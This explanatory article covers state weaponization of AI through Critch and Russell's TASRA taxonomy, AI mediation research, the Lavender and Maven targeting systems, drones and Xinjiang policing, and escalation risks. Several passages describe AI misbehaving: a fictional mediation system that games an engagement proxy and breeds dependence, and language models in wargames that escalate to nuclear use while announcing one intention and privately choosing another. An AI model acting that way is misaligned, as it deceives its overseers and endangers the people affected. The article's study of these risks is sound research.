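# State weaponization of AI in war, civil conflict and policing

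## Critch and Russell's account of state weaponization

State weaponization of AI is a state's deliberate use of AI to harm or coerce people in war, civil war or policing. The term comes from *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. They set out to list all the ways AI could harm whole societies, and state weaponization is the sixth and last item on their list.

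Critch and Russell use "societal-scale harm" to mean harm to a society rather than to individual persons, though they also count harm to individuals and groups if it is widespread enough. They do not specify how widespread it must be, but presumably a campaign of many thousands of wrongful drone strikes would count and a single strike would not.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A targeting support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. That person's role matters only if they have human control, meaning a real ability to understand, decide on and stop a use of force. An officer who formally approves a list of targets too long to read has very little control. Critch and Russell mention lethal autonomous weapons only in passing and do not mention targeting support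 systems, but their category of state weaponization is broad enough to include both.

### The decision tree

The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The engineer puts the condition to avoid at the root of a tree and tests some condition at each branch. If the possible answers at every branch are logically exhaustive (yes and no, say), then the endpoints have to cover every case. In TASRA the root is AI technology causing harm at a societal scale. The branches are five yes-or-no questions about accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The six endpoints are:

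1. Diffusion of responsibility: no single group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
2. "Bigger than expected": a unified group created it and did not expect it to have a major impact on society.
3. "Worse than expected": the creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk, and they were wrong.
4. Willful indifference: the creators saw the harm coming and accepted it as a side effect of some other goal, like profit.
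5. Criminal weaponization: the creators meant to do harm and were not acting for a state.
6. State weaponization: the creators meant to do harm and were acting on behalf of a government body.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that it is easy to make a taxonomy exhaustive. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't be useful. They want a taxonomy to reveal new risks or point to useful interventions. In the forum post announcing *TASRA*, Critch said he hoped the paper would make the case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. However, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which lists TASRA's six types among other schemes, describes the categories in this literature as "fairly subjective".

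The last question in the decision tree is whether the AI's *creators* are state actors, but the description of Type 6 is of AI *deployed* by states. The creator and the deployer are different whenever an army buys a commercial product. For example, a company with no wish to hurt anyone might build image-recognition software that a military then uses to pick targets. Read literally, the tree puts this case under Type 2, which covers the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype, or under Type 4 if the company foresaw the military use, but never under Type 6. Critch and Russell probably meant to count a state that adapts a system for harm as one of its creators, but they do not say so.

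### The argument of section 2.6

Critch and Russell discuss state weaponization in section 2.6 of the paper. They begin by saying that techniques that stop criminals from weaponizing AI could also stop states that lack strong AI laboratories.

Critch and Russell suggest a technique called program obfuscation. Suppose a developer wants to release a tool that describes any image, but does not want anyone to use it to track people. The developer can add a second program that checks whether an image is acceptable (for instance, that it contains no people) and allows a description only if it is. A competent hacker could remove the check and run the rest. Obfuscation prevents this by scrambling the combined program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can separate its parts. The theoretical basis for this is called indistinguishability obfuscation, which Critch and Russell concede was too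 inefficient to be practical in 2023. Obfuscation also protects only the programs that developers release in scrambled form, so it would not stop a state that can train its own model.

Critch and Russell next consider more capable states, starting with some people's optimistic view that nations could settle wars by pitting drones against drones to find out who would have won, without killing anyone. They grant that this would be a major improvement on present warfare "if taken no further", but worry that the same capability is not technologically far from the mass killing of people. The optimistic view does seem to need a restraint that the technology cannot supply, because the side that loses the drone battle still has people who can fight on, and the side that wins still has drones. Critch and Russell argue that escalation could then lead to unprecedented violence and death, and to widespread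 fear and oppression in the populations that mass killings had targeted.

Critch and Russell make their whole argument about harm from state weaponization in one paragraph. They illustrate each of Types 1 to 4 with at least one fictional story showing how the harm might unfold. They deliberately omit stories for criminal weaponization because such misuse is easy to imagine. For state weaponization, they give no story, historical case or estimate of how likely or how large the harm might be.

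The mismatch is worst for civil war and policing. In the decision tree, Critch and Russell write that a state's use of AI for war, civil war or policing "can easily yield societal-scale harm". Section 2.6 mentions neither civil war nor policing, and its remark about oppression comes closest. The paper does contain a story about police, but Critch and Russell place it under Type 1 because nobody in it intends the outcome. In the story, employers use a freely available algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested, and those applicants lose work and more often turn to theft. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests feed back into its predictions. Critch and Russell therefore give no reasons for their claim that harm comes easily from domestic repression, where a government does intend the outcome.

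Most of section 2.6 is about remedies. Critch and Russell ask whether computer scientists can contribute anything to world peace besides refusing to work on such weapons. They propose research on tools for mediation and on methods for sharing control of powerful systems. They concede that any given attempt is unlikely to succeed, but argue that the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

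### The mediation game

An AI system could propose a compromise when two countries would both gain from a treaty but cannot agree on terms. Critch and Russell reason that it must first be able to formulate a plan that one party finds acceptable and the other can understand. They suggest studying this ability in a three-player cooperative video game.

Bob has the screen and controller for a video game but doesn't know the goal. Alice, on the other side of the world, can see the goal but has no controller. She can write Bob a message, which carries a points penalty representing the effort of writing an email, or she can pick one without penalty from a list drafted by an AI assistant called Medi. The team's score is Bob's game score minus the penalties for the messages Alice wrote herself. Suppose two messages from Alice, with a penalty of 3 points each, would get Bob to 10 points. The team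 would score 4. If one of Medi's suggestions gets Bob to 8, the team scores 8, even though Bob's own score is lower. At first Alice's own messages will be much better than Medi's, and the research question is whether Medi can become useful with practice over many different games and partners.

The game is formally a decentralized POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a standard model in which several decision-makers each see part of a situation and act towards one shared score. The shared score is a limitation because it means Alice and Bob want the same thing, so the game measures communication and contains no conflict. Critch and Russell know this, and propose a symmetrical version as the next step, in which Alice and Bob each have goals, each can affect the other's, and Medi can send both of them a message that becomes a contract if both accept. They do not say how to score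 this version, which is arguably the hard part.

Researchers have since tried out parts of AI mediation. The study closest to a real war is *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. An algorithm picked out the statements with support across the divide, a language model condensed them, representatives of each side reviewed the wording, and everyone voted again. Five joint demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement among Israeli Jews, among Palestinian citizens of Israel, and among Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The first was an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages. This agreement is striking given the date, but the participants already worked for peace,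 and none of them was negotiating for a government. Konya and colleagues call it a case study and had little opportunity for controlled comparison. They also report that the United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform since 2020, including one during ceasefire negotiations in Libya, though in Libya the software only collected and ranked opinions and a human mediated.

Controlled experiments on AI mediation exist for much smaller disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator stepped in, but not after a human one did. With an AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended in a walk-out, compared with 54% with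 no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) covers only the preparation before two parties meet, in an invented conflict between roommates. A commercial AI mediator is starting to receive real disputes over deposits and refunds, but its founder said in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that its pilots were only beginning to produce case data.

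For armed conflict, the available measurement is of the advice chatbots give. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation, scored six leading chatbots on scenarios from its own work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. Its report *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) found that the average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 in 2025 to 37.1 in 2026. The best model scored 47, below the pass mark of 50. Practitioners seem to want something more modest than Medi. After a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, recommend tools that human mediators control, starting with a narrow pilot for simulating scenarios. None of this work shows AI getting two governments to reach an agreement.

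### Sharing control of a powerful system

The other proposal addresses wars over AI itself. If two nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned system should do, each may race to build its own. The mathematics comes from an earlier paper by Critch and Russell, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

The obvious design for a shared system gives each party a fixed weight and has the system maximise the weighted sum of what the parties want, $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this design when the parties hold the same beliefs about the world. Critch and Russell proved in 2017 that it breaks down when they do not. Their standard is Pareto optimality: no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. To meet that standard, the system must at every step choose the action that maximises

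$$w^1\,P^1(o)\,E^1 + w^2\,P^2(o)\,E^2$$

Here $o$ is everything the system has observed so far, $P^1(o)$ is the probability that party 1 gave in advance to those observations (given the system's own actions), and $E^1$ is how well party 1 would expect to do from the action. The same goes for party 2. Each party's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability it gave to the observations.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5. Alice gave an event a probability of 0.9, Bob gave it 0.1, and the event happens. Their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. From then on the system works mostly for Alice, although neither person's wants or needs have changed. If the same thing happens with a second, independent event, Bob's weight falls to about 0.01.

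Critch and Russell's 2017 paper uses a cake to show why two people might both agree to a policy that will leave one of them with nothing. Half a cake is worth 20 to each person, a whole cake 30, and none 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. Giving it all to Alice if it is red and all to Bob if it is green gives each an expected 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy, and no system that puts fixed weights on their interests can offer both of them as much. The policy is a bet, and it appeals to both because at least one of them is wrong about the cake. Together they expect 54, but the cake will yield only 30 under this policy and would have yielded 40 if they had split it.

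A government that was confident in its forecasts could rationally accept such a deal. If those forecasts proved wrong and its weight fell close to zero a few years later, it would have good reason to leave the agreement and, unlike Bob, an army to back that decision. Critch and Russell require that the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. They also assume that each party knows the other's beliefs at the outset, and they leave for future work the case where the parties keep some active control over the system. States hide their beliefs and rarely give up control, so the theorem describes an ideal agreement more than one that would hold.

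*TASRA* presents the same difficulty as a trade-off between fairness and reaching a deal at all. Medi might close a negotiation with a plan that is great for Alice and terrible for Bob in a way Bob cannot recognise in advance. But if Medi withholds any plan that appeals to Bob because of his mistaken beliefs, Bob may abandon the negotiation. Critch and Russell write that the only complete solution is to remove the difference in beliefs, and they hope mediation tools might help with that.

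### Where the account strains

If two rival states each deliberately deploy automated defences, and the systems react to each other and start a war that neither government ordered, the case could fit either Type 6 or Type 1. Type 6 fits because each system was built to do harm by a military that is accountable for it. Type 1 fits because no one is accountable for the interaction between the systems, as in its standard example, the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many firms together drove down the US stock market. The tree's classification depends on whether the harm is attributed to "a system" or to "the two systems together", and there is no rule for choosing. The choice matters because the remedies differ. For Type 1, Critch and Russell recommend shared norms of behaviour for the interacting systems and an institution to oversee them. For Type 6, they recommend reducing the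 incentives to fight, which does little about a war that nobody had an incentive to start. They mention escalation in Section 2.6 but don't explain how it would happen.

Critch and Russell present AI mediation between states as a cause of war in section 2.3 and as a remedy for war in section 2.6, but they do not connect the two. Section 2.3, on Type 3, includes "The Corrupt Mediator", a story about a fictional company called Mediation.AI, whose software helps governments negotiate laws and treaties. The company trains the software to increase user engagement, as a proxy for good performance. The software learns to keep resolving short-term disputes, to the relief of the staff involved, while the agreements between their governments grow more complex and the governments come to depend on the software. Trade declines, incentives to cooperate weaken, and wars gradually become more frequent.

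The game with Medi has a better training signal than the story does, since Bob's score measures results and not engagement. But a treaty has no such score, or has one only decades later, and a developer who needs feedback this year will be tempted to use whatever is available, such as whether the negotiators were satisfied. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, which involved a dispute over a basketball jersey, mood improved but the rate of agreement did not measurably rise, so a better mood doesn't necessarily mean more agreement. The game's scoring also has a smaller version of the story's flaw. The team gains whenever Alice picks one of Medi's messages instead of writing an equally good one herself, and it loses nothing if she gradually forgets how to write her own.

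## How AI changes whom a state can find and attack

Critch and Russell do not explain how AI would let a state harm more people than it already can, but much of the explanation lies in the work done before anyone fires a weapon. In a war, a civil war or a police operation, someone has to collect data about a population, identify people or objects of interest, choose which of them to act against, approve the choice, and carry out the attack or arrest. Every step used to require many staff, which limited how many targets a state could pursue.

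Phones, cameras and drones made it cheap to collect data years ago, and states ended up with far more than their analysts could look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software now does the initial sorting, so identifying one more person or vehicle takes almost no extra work. The software can also rank possible targets and suggest a weapon. A person usually still approves each target, but has less time for each as the number of proposed targets grows. A cheap drone can then carry out the attack in place of an aircraft or a squad of soldiers. Arrests have probably changed least, because police still have to go and detain people, though a government acting against its own citizens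 already has their photographs, addresses and phone records.

Fewer staff also means fewer people who might refuse an order. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped shooting at protesters and changed sides, and the dictatorship collapsed. A ruler who can find organisers with software and send drones or a small loyal unit after them depends less on ordinary conscripts. This is plausible, but none of the cases below documents a ruler using AI to get around people who refused orders.

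### The arithmetic of a target list

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. (The numbers don't describe any real system.) Software flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, so it lists 9,000 fighters and 19,800 of the 990,000 other people. Only 31% of the 28,800 names are correct, although the software classifies about 98% of the population correctly. Because non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1, even a 2% error rate among them produces more wrong names than correct ones. To make the list 90% correct while still catching 9,000 fighters, the developers would have to cut that error rate to about 0.1%.

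Human review could remove the errors, given enough time. A team of 20 could check the list's 28,800 names in one eight-hour day at 20 seconds a name, but would need 180 working days at an hour a name. The result also depends on what the reviewers check. If all the fighters and half of the wrongly flagged people are men, checking only that each person is a man leaves 9,900 innocent men on the list, and fewer than half of the people still on it are fighters.

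The same arithmetic applies to police watchlists, where the wanted people are often much rarer. If cameras scan 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are wanted, and the system catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, the police get 90 correct matches and about 1,000 wrong ones. An officer can at least check identity cards and release people who were wrongly matched, if the government wants its police to correct mistakes.

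### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of a real AI-generated list of suspected militants is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said the system learned from data on known operatives, analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. By their account, the army set a threshold score, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

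About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90% correct. The officers said the army then let them act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names.

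If the 90% held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That would be fewer than 2 in 1,000 of Gaza's other residents, a remarkably low error rate compared with the example above. Rich surveillance data might make this possible. But the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, and a source who worked with the system's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. Reviewers who define "operative" that loosely will count some civilians as correctly flagged. Officers also lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and an accuracy figure measured at a higher threshold does not carry over to a lower one.

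The Israeli army, the IDF (2024), rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it can never be the sole basis for an attack. It says an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

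The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did under pressure, but they conflict over whether software scored people at all. +972 Magazine has some further evidence on that point from footage of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of the remaining disagreement, but the army's statement does not include any.

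### Maven in Iran

The US military's main targeting support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. According to CSIS, its image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video. An operator then selects one, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, time and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that the system also ranks targets by importance and helps evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

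Maven's largest documented use has been in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, though it does not explain how it calculated the earlier limit. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

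On the first day, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare gives the death toll as over 170, mostly children, while a UN mission counted 157 dead. The site had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. By September, however, Bloomberg had reported that an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike to a combination of old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan 2026), whose headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes 2026). In late October the Pentagon had still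 not published its inquiry.

Public accounts suggest that this error came from an outdated record, unlike the error in the arithmetic above. Planners have made such mistakes without AI, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after using faulty maps. The case against Maven is that, at more than 1,000 targets a day, nobody was likely to look at a recent photograph and notice a school.

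### Drones in Ukraine, Libya and Sudan

In Ukraine, AI has mostly changed the last step of an attack. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by radio, and jamming or terrain often cuts the link just before impact. With newer drones, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and software then tracks it through the camera and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare, estimated that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do what previously took eight or nine. These are rough ranges, not results from a controlled trial. A person still picks the target, so the drone isn't a fully autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call the drone off if a civilian walks into view.

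A weapon that also chose its own target would go further, and one may have been used in Libya's civil war. A UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government had "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news reports in 2021 cited the panel as the source for saying that an autonomous weapon had killed people, but the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that any particular attack took place in autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to select the target. The panel's report is evidence that someone sent a weapon with this claimed capability to the war, but it does little to show that the weapon chose its own targets there.

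Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, at war since April 2023, both use imported drones heavily. A drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher in September 2025 killed around 70 people. Public accounts do not establish that either side uses AI to choose targets. An attacker who does not care who is inside a mosque, market or power station can hit it without AI, using a remote pilot or fixed coordinates.

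### Policing in China

Xinjiang is the clearest case in policing of the whole chain from data collection to detention. The government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in this region of north-western China from 2017. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' mobile app, had a security firm reverse-engineer it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app sent officers instructions to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity, driving a car registered to someone else, or having WhatsApp on their phone. Officers visited these people, filed reports through the app and could recommend detention.

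In one week of June 2017, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of those people, or 64%, to "education and training" camps and placed another 706 under criminal detention. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated and described the camps as vocational training against extremism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The platform was probably finding the people its rules described, rather than producing false matches, but those rules treated ordinary life as suspicious.

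Elsewhere in China the harm is harder to see because it consists of protests that do not happen. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. They found that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. They used the weather to test whether the technology worked, because unrest itself prompted purchases and would have skewed a simple comparison of places with more and fewer cameras. Good weather makes protest more likely, and its effect was weaker in places that had already bought more of the technology. They took this as evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest, but acknowledged that they could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The design also can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of other things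 those places might have done at the same time, like training more police.

### The case that AI spares civilians

Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, none of which affect software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine could hold fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys the machine. He pointed to a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating non-combatants or their property. One of the officers in the Lavender investigation similarly said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend.

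Better information should also help. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If software assembles the data, the same analysts could check each target far more carefully. Software could also compare every old map with this month's satellite images, which might have identified the school in Minab before the strike. US Central Command seems to agree, as it expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A guided drone that hits one vehicle is also less dangerous to people nearby than a salvo of artillery.

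All of this is technically possible, but it depends on whether an army spends the time it saves on checking targets or on finding more of them. The officers who used Lavender described constant pressure to produce more targets, and the pace in Iran suggests a similar choice. An army could use the same tool for either purpose, but the number of targets is easier to measure than how carefully they were checked.

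To test the argument, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether AI proposed the target, how long people reviewed it, how much civilian harm the reviewers expected, and how much an independent investigation later found. They would then compare similar strikes with and without AI under the same rules of engagement, ideally as different units received the software at different times. They would also need to count total deaths, since a system that halves the deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes kills more people.

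No such data are public, and the US military may not have them. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said afterwards that Maven had helped to identify that night's targets. When Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, asked about his death two years later, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether the official had been referring to the strike that killed him. Some records could exist, because the agency that supplies Maven's image analysis puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products.

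The closest thing to a test of whether AI spares civilians is a before-and-after comparison from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes that investigation, reports 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came from more strikes and one-third from more deaths per strike. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and let lower-ranking officers approve them, which could explain both changes. The comparison doesn't support the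 claim that AI spares civilians, but it also can't show that AI killed more of them.

### How much of the harm comes from AI

Gaza and Xinjiang both reach societal scale by any reasonable definition. In both, a change of policy came first. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army decided after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target at home, whatever his rank. Two of the sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, when it had previously permitted none. The army made these decisions itself, but it did not know who most of the junior members were, so it could not have carried out the policy on anything like the same scale without a system like Lavender to identify them.

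Air forces killed huge numbers of civilians long before AI. The firebombing of Tokyo in 1945 killed around 100,000 people in one night. The ability to pick out tens of thousands of individuals and attack them at home seems new in Gaza, if the officers are right. In Xinjiang the software contributed less. Many of the platform's rules were simple if-then tests that need no machine learning, and the government also had to employ large numbers of police and officials to collect the data, visit homes and run the camps. Without the platform, a similar campaign would probably have been slower and even more arbitrary, but it could still have detained many people.

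The air war on Iran was large, but the evidence that AI caused civilian deaths there rests mainly on one strike and an unpublished inquiry. In Sudan the harm is enormous, but no one has shown that AI contributed. Ukraine is an intermediate case because cheap piloted drones were already killing soldiers in great numbers, and self-guidance makes each drone more likely to hit. Ordinary drones had changed remote killing well before this. Earlier US drones over Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan could already watch a moving target and fire at it (Newcastle University, 2026). People still had to watch the video, and AI has done more to remove that limit than any other.

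## How automated systems and AI advice can escalate a conflict

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Critch and Russell warn about it but do not explain it. AI could contribute in at least three ways: automated systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene, one side could misread the other's signals or accidents, and leaders could take advice from AI models that tend to recommend force. The worry about speed rests mostly on an analogy with the stock market, and the worry about misreading on a few historical near misses and errors. Only AI advice has been tested in many experiments, and their results differ enormously.

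### Automated systems that react to each other

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. One fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 futures contracts on a share index between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., and other firms' algorithms passed contracts rapidly among themselves, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Mary Schapiro (2010), then the chief US market regulator, told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points, about 5.5%, in five minutes and then regained 543 points in a minute and a half. Each program followed its own rules, and together they produced a crash that nobody had decided to cause.

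Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces could have a "flash war" of the same kind. For example, two countries' drones might patrol a border under orders to return fire. If one drone's software mistook a manoeuvre for an attack and fired, the drones opposite would fire back, and both sides' systems could send reinforcements before any officer understood what had happened. Scharre expects fighting at this speed along a whole front only after several decades. But navies and air-defence units have had automatic modes since the 1980s, because incoming missiles can leave no time for a human decision. Competition could spread such modes further, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, even if the faster force makes worse decisions.

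In a simple model, speed is dangerous only when each reply is more forceful than the last. If each side answers the last attack with 1.2 times as much force, then after $n$ exchanges the force is $1.2^n$ times its starting level, which passes 100 at the 26th exchange. That takes 26 days at one exchange a day, which gives leaders time to telephone each other, consult allies or back down, but only 4 minutes 20 seconds at one exchange every ten seconds. If each reply is only 0.8 times as forceful as the last, the fighting falls to about 0.3% of its starting level after 26 exchanges, and a faster pace ends it sooner. Replies can grow even when both sides mean to respond exactly in kind. If each side judges every attack to be 20% worse than the sender intended, the ratio is also 1.2.

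Armies have a limited supply of missiles, and a missile takes minutes to arrive, so ten-second exchanges are more plausible in cyberattacks or between drones already in contact than between two countries' armed forces. No documented conflict has escalated this way. In the 2003 accidents Scharre mentions, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, but there was no automated opponent.

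The comparison with markets does not extend to how the crash ended. Terrence Duffy (2010), whose company CME Group runs the futures market, explained in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that its software paused trading for five seconds after a steep fall, and prices then began to recover. The stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades in 326 securities. Two armies at war have no shared exchange that can pause them both, and deaths cannot be undone.

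Even in the market, the pause worked only where it applied. Duffy believed that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares, orders moved to exchanges that had not. More than two minutes after the futures had stopped falling, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania wants military leaders to learn from the safeguards regulators added after the crash. A state could program its weapons to stop after a set number of attacks and wait for a person. But the state may lose if its enemy keeps firing during the pause, so each side would need a reason to trust that the other's weapons will stop too.

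### Misread signals and accidents

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system's satellites were new and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were 50/50, but he told his superiors, correctly, that the system was malfunctioning.

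Scharre argues that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers told it to. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him on 80,000 Hours, objected that a modern language model has plenty of context about the stakes and can learn to be cautious. This is a fair objection to treating all automation as if it followed fixed rules. But Petrov's judgment depended on distrusting his own side's equipment, and none of the experiments below tests whether a model would do that.

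People also misread signals without AI. Defense One (2015) uses Petrov to argue for a "human circuit breaker" in autonomous systems, but concedes that humans make mistakes too, as when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The crew had mistaken the airliner, with 290 people on board, for an attacking fighter.

Autonomous weapons could make a government's intentions harder to judge. If a piloted aircraft crosses a border, its government can ask the pilot why. An autonomous drone might cross because of an order, a software fault or a hacker, and at first even its owner may not know which. The owner can say it was an accident, but a government that had sent the drone deliberately would say the same. Scharre also points out that soldiers can follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and he doubts that AI systems would understand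 the consequences the same way.

### Experiments on AI advice

AI can affect escalation without controlling any weapon. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but a model could still summarise the intelligence or draft the options that a leader sees.

Researchers began testing language models in simulated military crises in earnest in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every model escalated at first and none showed a predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts,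 and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) describes a much more detailed simulation, in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They were given descriptions of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without numbers to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

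The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. Tactical weapons are for use against forces in the disputed area, and strategic strikes threaten the opponent's country itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

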